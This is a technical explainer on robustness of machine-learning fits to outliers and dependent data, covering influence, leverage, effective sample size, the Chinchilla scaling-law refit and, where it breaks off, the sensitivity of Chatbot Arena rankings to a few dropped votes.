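# Robustness of machine-learning models to outliers, heavy-tailed data and clustered or autocorrelated training data

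## How training data can make a model unstable

Training sets a machine-learning model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, from a collection of examples. The model is robust if modest faults in those examples, such as a mistyped value or a batch of repeated records, change its parameters and predictions only slightly. Robust statistics grew out of work by Peter Huber and Frank Hampel in the 1960s on estimates with one or a few parameters. Language models with billions of parameters train on data with the same faults, but only part of the older theory applies to them.

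### Fitting and the i.i.d. assumption

Most training methods choose the parameters that minimise an average loss. The loss is a number for how badly the model, at some setting θ of its parameters, describes a single example. For examples X₁ to Xₙ the fitted parameters are

θ̂ = the value of θ that minimises (1/n) · [loss(X₁, θ) + … + loss(Xₙ, θ)]

The standard name for estimates of this form is M-estimators (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025, *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*). Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a probability model, is a special case. The simplest example has one parameter, a single number that summarizes a list of values. The best choice is the mean if the loss is the squared distance between that number and each value, and the median if the loss is the distance itself.

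A computer can minimise an average loss over any list of records, but using the fitted model on new data, or stating how precise its parameters are, relies on assumptions. The usual assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) distinguishes the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the examples at hand, from the population risk, which is the expected loss on a fresh draw. If the examples are identically distributed, the empirical risk for any fixed parameters is an unbiased estimate of the population risk. Independence determines how fast this estimate improves as examples are added. The chance errors of independent examples partly cancel, so the mean of n values with variance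 σ² has variance σ²/n, and its standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The standard errors of fitted parameters shrink at the same rate under mild conditions, and ordinary error bars depend on this result.

### Three meanings of "instability"

A model is unstable, in the main sense of the word, if a small change in its training data causes a large change in its fitted parameters or predictions. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, adds that the word means little until one specifies an aim and a perturbation. For example, removing 1% of the training examples may barely change a model's predictions but substantially change its individual parameters.

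People also call a result unstable when its error bars are too narrow, so that a repeat of the study lands well outside them. This can happen even if the parameters don't change at all. For example, copying each number in the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 a hundred times leaves the mean at 3 but reduces its standard error, as calculated by the usual formula, from 0.71 to 0.06, even though the copies add no information.

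Training can also break down midway. There is no formula for the minimum of a neural network's loss, so training moves towards a low point in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. A bad step can move the parameters to a point where the loss is far higher. Engineers call this sudden jump a loss spike. Some runs recover from it, while others diverge. Because the problem arises in the search for a minimum, it can occur even when changing a few examples would barely move the minimum itself.

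### Faults in the data

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | A training example far from the pattern that the rest of the data follow | A patient's weight of 700 kg, because a clerk left out the decimal point |
| Heavy-tailed data | Extreme values are common enough that a few can dominate a sum or an average | One hurricane costs an insurer more than all its other claims that year |
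| Contamination | A share of the examples comes from a different statistical process | One thermometer in fifty reports Fahrenheit in a Celsius dataset |
| Cluster | A group of examples that resemble one another because they share a source | Thirty pupils with the same teacher |
| Autocorrelation | Similarity between examples that are close in time or space | Today's temperature is close to yesterday's |

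The same value can be an outlier for different reasons. MIT's course notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* list broken sensors, careless data collection, malicious inputs and real but rare events, such as an albino animal in a collection of photographs. The notes advise against discarding outliers blindly, since rare events are valid data. This advice matters most for heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are part of the process under study and a model fitted without them misrepresents it.

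Contamination has a standard formula, which goes back to Huber:

P = (1−ε)F + εQ

F is the distribution of interest, Q is some other distribution, ε is the share of examples that come from Q, and P is the distribution the analyst samples from. Suppose the true temperature is 20 °C and one reading in fifty is in Fahrenheit, where the same temperature is 68. Then ε = 0.02 and the average reading is too high by 0.02 × 48, or nearly one degree. Taking more readings would not reduce this error, because they would also come from P.

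The harm from contamination depends on where Q lies as well as on ε. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, estimate the model's parameters and ε together. Their estimates come close to the truth when most of the outliers fall where the fitted model puts little probability, but are less accurate when the outliers overlap with the ordinary data. For example, if some Fahrenheit readings are mixed into Celsius air temperatures, a 68 stands out, but a 32 from a freezing day looks like a hot afternoon.

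### Influence and breakdown

The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a mean and median of 3. Changing the 5 to 500 raises the mean to 102 but leaves the median at 3.

The two loss functions explain the difference. At the minimum of the average squared loss, the distances above and below must balance. The value 500 lies 398 above 102, and the other four values lie 101, 100, 99 and 98 below it, which also makes 398. So an example's pull on the mean grows with its distance, without limit. Under plain distance every example pulls equally hard, and the median only needs as many values on one side as on the other. (The Huber loss, quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, is a compromise.)

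The influence function turns this into a general measure. Mix a tiny share ε of examples at some point x into the distribution F, recompute the estimate T, and divide the change by ε:

IF(x; T, F) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1−ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

where δₓ is the distribution that always yields x. For a mean μ the mixture has mean (1−ε)μ + εx, so the influence function is simply x − μ. Adding 500 as a sixth value to the original list shows it at work. The influence is 500 − 3 = 497, the newcomer makes up a sixth of the data, and the mean rises by 497/6, or about 83. The median goes from 3 to 3.5, and it would do so for any sixth value of 4 or more. As Marusic and colleagues set out, the influence function of an M-estimator is proportional to the derivative of its loss, so a loss whose slope has a ceiling also puts a ceiling on the influence of an example.

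Fujisawa and colleagues point out that this measure describes only a vanishingly small amount of contamination. It may be inaccurate when 10% of the records are wrong. The breakdown point deals with larger amounts. It is the smallest share of examples that, if replaced by arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives 1/n for the mean of n values, since a single bad value is enough, and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. For the median of five values, that is three out of five. In long lists it approaches one half, which is about the highest possible, because past that point the bad values are the majority. An estimate with a high breakdown point can still move when fewer values are bad. For example, changing the 1 and the 2 in the list to 500 moves the median from 3 to 5.

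### Leverage in least squares

A regression predicts an outcome y from inputs x, and an example can be extreme in either. Extreme inputs are the more treacherous. In least squares, which minimises the average squared error, the fitted outcomes are a fixed matrix H times the observed ones:

H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here X is the table of inputs, with one row per example. The leverage hᵢ of example i is the i-th diagonal entry of H. It is how much the fitted value at that example changes when its own outcome changes by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 (*Influence Sketching*, 2016), and with p parameters it averages p/n.

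Four points at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) lie on a line of slope 1. Adding a fifth at (20, 0) changes the least-squares slope to −0.12. The new point has a leverage of 0.984, so the fitted line passes almost through it. Its residual, the gap between the observed and the fitted outcome, is only 0.32, the smallest of the five. The largest, 1.76, belongs to (4, 4), so an analyst who removed the point with the largest residual would discard a good example and keep the outlier.

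Dividing by 1 − hᵢ undoes the disguise. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) gives the change in the parameters that example i causes as

(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where eᵢ is the residual. In the example 0.32/0.016 = 20, which is exactly the distance by which the line through the other four points misses the fifth. Cook's distance, a common diagnostic, combines residual and leverage in this way.

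Changing the loss does not fix the problem. Under absolute loss, the slope for the five points is −0.11, which is hardly better, because absolute loss shares the median's resistance to bad outcomes but does not resist bad inputs. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) states more generally that regression M-estimators with a convex loss have a breakdown point of 1/n.

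### How many examples dependent data are worth

The main problem with clustered or autocorrelated data is its effect on the error bars. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the dependent examples in the dataset.

For clusters, let ρ be the correlation between two members of the same cluster. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) computes it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters: 0 if membership makes no difference, 1 if all members are identical. The sum of m values with variance σ² each has variance mσ² if they are independent. Correlation adds a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1+(m−1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing by it gives

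effective sample size = n / (1+(m−1)ρ)

With 1,000 records in clusters of 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the records carry about as much information as 182 independent records. Error bars that ignore the clusters are too narrow by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3.

Collecting more records from the same clusters soon stops helping. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), on a language model's repeated answers to the same problem, notes that one cluster is worth at most 1/ρ independent observations. With ρ = 0.5 the limit is two, and ten records already provide 1.8. Clusters of unequal size reduce the effective sample size more than their average size suggests, because m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Ninety clusters of 10 and one of 100 also make 1,000 records, but m is now 19 and the effective sample size drops to 100.

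For autocorrelated data the correlation fades with distance. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), on fluid simulations, gives the general form: divide n by one plus twice the sum of the correlations at lags 1, 2, 3 and so on, with slightly less weight on the longer lags. In a first-order autoregressive series each value is ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise (all measured from the mean), so the correlations are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. For ρ = 0.8 they add up to 4, and the divisor is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. In general the result is

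effective sample size ≈ n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)

so 1,000 such points count as about 111, and naive error bars are too narrow by a factor of three. The formula drops a small term that matters only in short series. By the exact variance in *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018), it changes the variance here by less than half a percent.

Both formulas are for estimating a mean, and the same data can have a different effective sample size when estimating something else. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studied how precisely a sample determines a cutoff, such as the score that 90% of pupils fall below. This depends on how strongly members of a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. In a collection of scored documents, the correlation within clusters was 0.135 for the median and 0.027 for the 95th percentile. The same 1,000 or so rows were worth 217 independent observations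 for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

To calculate the effective sample size for a correlation between two series, ρ is replaced by the product of their autocorrelations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) gives the example of a conversation of 200 exchanges, with autocorrelations of 0.8 in one measure and 0.33 in the other. The effective sample size is about 117, which raises the p-value for a correlation of 0.15 from 0.034 to 0.11, so the correlation is no longer significant.

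Schessl also examined 202 real conversations between people and language models. Of 65 associations that passed a standard screen that treated every exchange as independent, 30 (46.2%) failed once the analysis allowed for dependence between exchanges. That share cannot be assumed to be typical, because the conversations came from four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the exchanges, and the failure shares in three public dialogue collections were 0%, 0% and 5.3%.

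Dependence sometimes does little harm. Ziemann and Tu (2022) proved in *Learning with little mixing* that, after an initial stretch of data, least squares on a time series can have an error of the same order as on i.i.d. data. They assume that the model class contains the true relationship and that the noise is unpredictable from the past. Schessl's product is consistent with this, since it is zero if either series has no autocorrelation. So strong autocorrelation in an input does not by itself prove that a model has effectively learned from fewer examples than the dataset contains.

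### Deletion, the bootstrap and cross-validation

The jackknife, cross-validation and the bootstrap all test a fitted model by changing its training set. All three are older than modern machine learning. Yu traces the jackknife, which leaves out examples, to 1949, cross-validation to 1974 and the bootstrap to 1979.

Leave-one-out deletion removes one example, refits the model, records the change, and repeats this for every example. For least squares, the leverage formula gives all n results from a single fit. The procedure measures the effect of one example without assuming that the data are i.i.d., but using it to test the whole fit assumes that harmful examples act singly. Adding a second copy of the bad point (20, 0) to the regression above gives a slope of −0.13. Deleting either copy only changes the slope to −0.12, so each looks harmless, but deleting both restores it to 1.

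The bootstrap draws n examples from the training set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the model on the draw, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 500, it clearly shows that the mean is unstable. About a third of the draws miss the 500 and have a mean of 4 or less, while the rest have a mean above 100. But the bootstrap can only redraw values already in the sample, so with heavy tails it cannot account for extreme values that have not yet appeared. It also assumes that the examples are i.i.d., or at least interchangeable. If they are not, drawing them one at a time breaks up the dependence and makes the spread too small, which can be remedied by drawing whole clusters or blocks of time. Bootstrap draws can also be used to make predictions more stable. Bagging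 does this by averaging the models fitted to many draws, and *Stability via resampling* (2024) extends the method to other kinds of estimate.

Cross-validation estimates how well a model predicts new data. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a version that shuffles the examples, splits them into K parts (usually 5 or 10), fits the model on all parts but one, and measures its errors on the part held out, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The total error is a good estimate if the held-out examples are as unfamiliar to the model as new data would be. Clustered data violate this condition because shuffling spreads each cluster across the parts. If 1,000 records in clusters of 10 are shuffled and split into five parts, a held-out record has on average about seven of the other nine records from its cluster in the training set, so a model that merely recognises those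 records will score well.

Even on i.i.d. data, a good cross-validation score is little evidence that a model's parameters are reliable. Yu gives the example of models that predict brain activity from film clips. They were fitted with the lasso, a regression that sets most parameters to exactly zero, and cross-validation was used to choose how many to keep. The models predicted well, but the choice of features was not reliable enough to interpret. A selection rule that also required stable estimates removed 60% of the features and reduced predictive performance by 1.3%.

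### Neural networks

These checks compare fitted parameters before and after a change in the data, which doesn't work for a neural network. Its loss has many low points, and some of them are equivalent. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. Tiny differences can also change where training ends up. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites two earlier experiments in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a very different network. It is therefore better to compare predictions, preferably example by example, because two classifiers that are both 90% accurate can still disagree on a fifth of the test set.

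Predictions also vary when the training data stay the same. The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so a new seed gives a somewhat different model. Measuring the effect of removing examples therefore requires a baseline for this variation. One way to get it is to retrain several times under different seeds on both the full and the reduced data, then check whether the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread within them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports such a baseline for fine-tuning a language model, with everything but the seed held fixed. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar people usually quote, and the project had until then been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

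Part of the spread between seeds can come from the test set. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 10,000 for testing, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. The paper attributes nearly all of that gap to the limited number of test images rather than to real differences in quality between the networks. The fine-tuning result suggests that this does not hold for every kind of training, so the baseline has to come from the same model, data and test as the effect being measured.

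## Outlying training runs in the Chinchilla scaling law

Training a large language model costs so much that developers usually do it only once. To choose its size in advance, they train many smaller models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known one:

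L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the language model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training data.

The Chinchilla scaling law is a small model with five parameters (E, A, B, α and β), and each of its training examples is a whole training run. Hoffmann and colleagues had just over 400 runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the law and got different parameters. Five outlying runs affected their fit, but the main fault in the original fit was that the optimiser stopped too early.

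### Decisions that rest on the law

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget C a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best compromise, raising N by a tiny percentage and lowering D by the same percentage leaves the loss unchanged, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N grows in proportion to C^a, where

a = β/(α+β)

and the best D grows in proportion to C^(1−a). If a = 0.5, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. If a is lower, the best ratio rises with the budget.

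Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had estimated a at 0.73 in an earlier scaling law, so developers used extra compute mainly to make models larger. The language model Gopher, for example, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. Reading the best size for each compute budget off the training curves gave 0.50, comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the formula gave 0.46. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same budget as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

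The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. Developers need the whole formula to plan such a model, since only the formula predicts the loss for any combination of N and D. Besiroglu and colleagues list work that took the five published numbers as given: a study of combined training and running costs, a study of carbon footprints, the design of a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama, a popular essay on running out of training text, and several of Epoch AI's own forecasts.

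### The Huber loss and its threshold

To fit the law, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The difference r between them is the residual, and r = 0.001 means that the prediction is off by about 0.1%. Squared error, written as r²/2, has a slope of r, which is the run's pull on the fit. The Huber loss limits that slope. It equals r up to a threshold δ and stays at δ beyond it. Adding up this slope from zero outwards gives the loss itself:

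Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ

Huber(r) = δ²/2 + δ(|r| − δ) = δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

Minimising the sum of these losses gives an M-estimator that behaves like a mean for small residuals and like a median for large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which has the following effect on three runs:

| Observed loss above the prediction by | Size of r | Pull under squared error | Pull under Huber loss |
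|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 70% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.001 |

Under squared error, the run that is 70% off affects the fit as much as 106 runs that are 0.5% off, while under the Huber loss it affects the fit only as much as one of them.

The threshold δ also affects how much the low-compute runs influence the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger δ made the law overfit these runs and predict larger held-out runs poorly, while a smaller δ made no difference. The low-compute runs had larger residuals, so the Huber loss in effect treated them as outliers and gave more weight to the high-compute runs. This weighting may suit a law meant for extrapolation, but it is a choice about which evidence to use. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, recommends choosing the loss to suit the distribution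 of the runs and the sources of noise.

A run's pull on log B is the capped slope multiplied by the share of the predicted loss that comes from the term B/D^β, and the cap does not limit that share. With the refitted parameters given below and a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the share is 19% for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 35% for one trained on 0.4. A run with very little data can therefore still pull almost twice as hard on B as an ordinary run, for the same reason that a point with extreme inputs has high leverage in least squares.

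### A refit from a published figure

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original table of losses, so they reconstructed part of it, covering 245 runs, from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper. They read each model's size and training compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the colour, to within about 0.01. At a loss of 2.5, an error of 0.01 is 0.4%, or four times the Huber threshold.

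Five of these runs were outliers. They were large models trained with only about 10¹⁹ operations, so they were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar amounts of compute. The cause is unknown. The main refit excludes these runs, and an appendix repeats it with them included. The standard errors of the main refit come from 4,000 bootstrap refits.

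| Parameter | Original fit | Refit without the five (240 runs) | Refit with the five (245 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 ± 124.6 | 463.3 ± 145.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 12,530 ± 61,650 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.044 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 | 0.345 ± 0.018 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 | 0.452 ± 0.054 |

(The numbers after ± are bootstrap standard errors.)

The five excluded runs make up 2% of the data. Putting them back raises β by 0.086, about four of the main refit's standard errors, and makes the standard error of B nearly 50 times larger, so the Huber loss did not stop them from strongly affecting the fit. But they can't be the reason the original fit was different, because putting them back moves β and E, the two parameters that differ significantly between the original fit and the refit, further from their original values.

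The appendix concludes that the five runs do not change the main findings. With them included, it gives a = 0.512 and an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter, but neither figure follows from the parameters printed beside them. The exponents give a = 0.567, and the full set puts the optimum near 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget. Because B is so uncertain, this is very weak evidence for a ratio of 6, but it means the 20-to-1 rule is more sensitive to these five runs than the appendix suggests.

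Uncertainty in reading the figure had less effect. The Shape of Code blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) extracted the points again and got model sizes that differed from Epoch AI's by about 10%. The post traces the gap to a reference line in the figure, which its author first placed at 40 billion parameters but which marks about 39.6 billion. Refitting the law with these different sizes moved each of the law's five fitted parameters by about one standard error or less.

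In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes listed in the 2022 Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its own descriptions of the models. They refitted the law with each version of the sizes and got a ratio near 20 training tokens per parameter every time. If every size N is wrong by the same factor c, the coefficient A in the law's A/N^α term changes by a factor of c^α to compensate, and the exponents stay the same. Adding a constant to every size affects the fit more. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model but adds only 0.25% to the largest, which changes the shape of the curve. As the constant went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481, and the best ratio varied with the compute budget.

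### Bootstrap refits that stopped early

The original paper had reported remarkable precision. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 80% of their runs 100 times, refitted the law to each draw, and found that the middle 80% of the estimates of a lay between 0.454 and 0.455. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues the standard error of a is 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05 wide. That is some 50 times wider than the original interval. Since standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, narrowing the interval 50-fold would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or 240 × 2,500 = 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. (If they drew the 80% without replacement, that would have halved the spread, which is a small part of the discrepancy.)

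Besiroglu and colleagues traced the faults in the published law to two causes. One was rounding. The Chinchilla paper gave β as 0.28, while a comment in its source files gave 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this difference inflates the data term by 13%. Rounding accounted for most of the poor fit to the reconstructed data, but the unrounded parameters still fitted significantly worse than the refit. Rounding also could not have narrowed the published confidence interval.

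The other cause was that the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. The sum and the average have their minimum at the same parameters, but an optimiser stops when the expected improvement from its next steps falls below a fixed tolerance, and averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement 400 times smaller. The low Huber threshold had already made the losses tiny, since a run that is 0.5% off contributes only 0.0000045.

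In every bootstrap refit, as in the original fit, the optimiser barely moved the parameters from their starting values, whichever training runs were sampled, so the 100 results agreed almost perfectly. A bootstrap shows how much the fit depends on the data only if each refit reaches its own minimum. Here the narrow spread reflected only how little the optimiser had moved, but it made a wrong answer look well supported.

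The same table in the 2022 paper contained a warning sign. Comparing models at fixed budgets had given an interval for a of 0.462 to 0.534, which was about 70 times wider than the interval from the parametric fit and did not overlap it. Multiplying the fitting loss by a thousand and fitting again would have tested the fit directly. This cannot move the minimum, so any change in the fitted parameters would show that the optimiser had stopped early.

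Other scaling-law fits can have the same problem. According to *(Mis)Fitting*, most optimisers used for scaling laws can in practice move the parameters only a short way from where they start, so a fit needs a dense set of starting points. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) adds that different optimisers can reach notably different solutions even from similar starting points. Hoffmann and colleagues had used a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result, but a grid helps little if every search stops too soon.

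The original fit implies an optimum of about 70 training tokens per model parameter, against about 20 for the refit, and the gap grows with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, the 2022 paper's tables list 94.1 trillion tokens according to the fitted formula, but 21.2 and 26.5 trillion according to the other two methods. The error did not affect Chinchilla's size because its designers chose 70 billion parameters, the top of the 40 to 70 billion range that the three methods suggested.

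Besiroglu and colleagues treat the refit's agreement with the other two methods as evidence for it. But at budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, their fit is still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Near-equal fits that extrapolate differently

Even a fully converged fit can leave the parameters poorly determined, because a change in one can offset a change in another. At 100 billion tokens, E + B/D^β is 2.015 with the refitted parameters and 1.995 with the original ones, a difference of 1%, even though the two values of B differ by a factor of five. At 10 trillion tokens, the difference is more than 4%.

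Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much predictions can differ between scaling laws that fit the same training runs similarly well. They used four real sets of runs: 123 of the Chinchilla runs, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from a study by Apple, and 81 from an open project called Delphi. They fitted the five-parameter law to each set by the usual method, from 3,125 starting points. Then they searched for other parameters that fitted the same runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest possible prediction at 300 times the largest training budget. The two extreme laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

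These extremes came from a local search, so the true ranges are at least this wide. Part of the disagreement, however, comes from the fitting method rather than the data. The usual method again missed the minimum, with fitting losses 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value, and a poor fit is easier to match than a good one. More starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore describe the risk of using the usual method, and better optimisation would remove part of that risk.

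To separate the two causes, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed to know the lowest possible fitting loss, which no search from a grid of starting points can guarantee. They used branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once:

1. They rewrite each power-law term so that raising any parameter raises every prediction for the training runs. For a single resource x, whose smallest value in the data is x₀, the term A/x^α becomes C·r^s, where C = A/x₀^α, r = e^(−α) and s = log(x/x₀).
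2. They divide the possible parameter values into boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Setting every parameter to its lower limit gives the lowest prediction in the box for each run, and setting every parameter to its upper limit gives the highest.
3. This yields a minimum error for the whole box. If a box allows predictions from 2.0 to 2.2 for a run with an observed loss of 2.5, every law in the box has a residual of at least log(2.5/2.2) = 0.128 for that run. Combining these unavoidable errors over all runs gives a fitting loss that no law in the box can beat.
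4. They discard any box whose minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, split the most promising remaining box in two, and repeat. The search ends when the best fit is provably within a chosen tolerance of the optimum.

A variant finds a guaranteed range for the prediction at the target scale across fits that are nearly equally good. It starts with the boxes that allow the most extreme predictions, discards those that cannot contain a good enough fit, and keeps splitting the rest until the most extreme remaining box contains only good enough fits.

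Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted a three-parameter law to an artificial dataset of ten runs, and fits within 1% of the best possible fitting loss still gave a wide range of predictions. The predicted loss at 300 times the training range varied from 0.120 to 0.239, and two of the fits gave estimates of the compute needed that differed by a factor of 74.6. They designed the dataset so that several laws would fit it well, so it proves that such ambiguity can remain after near-perfect optimisation, but not that it is common. For the five-parameter law, they could certify how good the best fit was, but a guaranteed range of predictions at a tight tolerance would have taken more compute than they had.

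A bootstrap resamples the runs and fits one law to each draw, whereas the near-equal search keeps the runs fixed and considers every law that fits them about equally well. The search would have exposed the problem with the 2022 fit, because a search that does not depend on starting values would have found better fits far from the published one. It also shows the most extreme forecasts directly, while a bootstrap with a converged optimiser reaches them only if they come from the best fit to some draw. But the near-equal range has no probability attached. The analyst chooses the tolerance, such as 1% in the fitting loss, and it doesn't reflect how noisy the runs are. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that their analysis ignores the randomness of each run. An 80% bootstrap interval and a near-equal range therefore measure different things, and a forecast far beyond the data needs both.

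### The choice of runs

Scaling laws sometimes disagree because researchers include different measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and their own 0.50 to losses recorded partway through training. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule, planned for 130 billion tokens, for every model. A loss recorded early in such a run is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point, which makes short training look worse than it is. Mlodozeniec and Frei summarise later work that also attributes the gap to differences in counting operations and in tuning.

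However, *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Choshen and colleagues in which adding measurements from partway through training made predictions substantially more accurate than using finished runs alone. The same study found that several small models can be more informative than one large model, because results vary between random seeds. The 2026 paper fitted its laws to averages over five training runs of each model.

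Deleting runs one at a time and refitting the curve takes little compute and tests such choices. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) did this for models that read tokens and for models that read raw bytes. The token curves changed little on average, while the byte curves varied more and were also more sensitive to how much weight the fit gave to large and small runs. Deleting single runs could still miss the effect of the five outliers in the Chinchilla data if they shift the fit together.

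A more direct test of a law meant for extrapolation is to leave out the runs that used the most compute and predict them from the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends doing this and checking the residuals, because an error in E can distort the exponents even when the fit looks good. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) held out roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute in five published collections, then refitted the law from scratch on 200 bootstrap draws of the rest. The Chinchilla formula's typical error on the held-out runs was about 2% for the Chinchilla collection and up to 10% for the others.

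Bryant and Liu also argue that the formula has the wrong shape at the extremes. For a fixed amount of data, it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, even one far too large for the data. They add a term to correct this and a ceiling on the loss. Their version predicted held-out runs better in 16 of 18 comparisons, which also covered image and physics models and training on repeated data. The five outliers were large models with very little data, so they may be sound runs in a range the original formula describes badly. If so, dropping them is reasonable for a law about well-trained models, but no runs then support the law below about 0.4 tokens per parameter.

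## A few votes that change the top of Chatbot Arena

Deleting examples one at a time can miss a harmful group. A stricter check looks for the most influential set, which is the group of a given size whose removal changes a fitted quantity most. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for such sets in the votes behind several public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these rankings, removing two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first.

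Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read two language models' answers, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. AI companies use the ranking based on these votes to evaluate and design new models. The 57,477 votes come from a release from the time of GPT-4, so the result applies to that dataset, not the current leaderboard.

### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each language model i has a score θᵢ, and

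P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that scores 1 point higher than its opponent has a 73% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the site fixes the score of one reference model.

Chatbot Arena fits the scores by logistic regression, the standard method for outcomes with two possible values. Each vote is a training example. Its inputs are +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others, and its outcome y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. To handle ties, Chatbot Arena counts each win as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss.

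Each vote has a limited pull on this fit, unlike an extreme point in least squares. Its inputs are never larger than 1, and its pull on the scores is y − p, where y is 1 if the first model wins and 0 if it loses, and p is the fitted probability that it wins. Upsets have the strongest pull. If the first model has a 95% chance of winning, the pull is −0.95 when it loses and 0.05 when it wins.

### Finding the votes to drop

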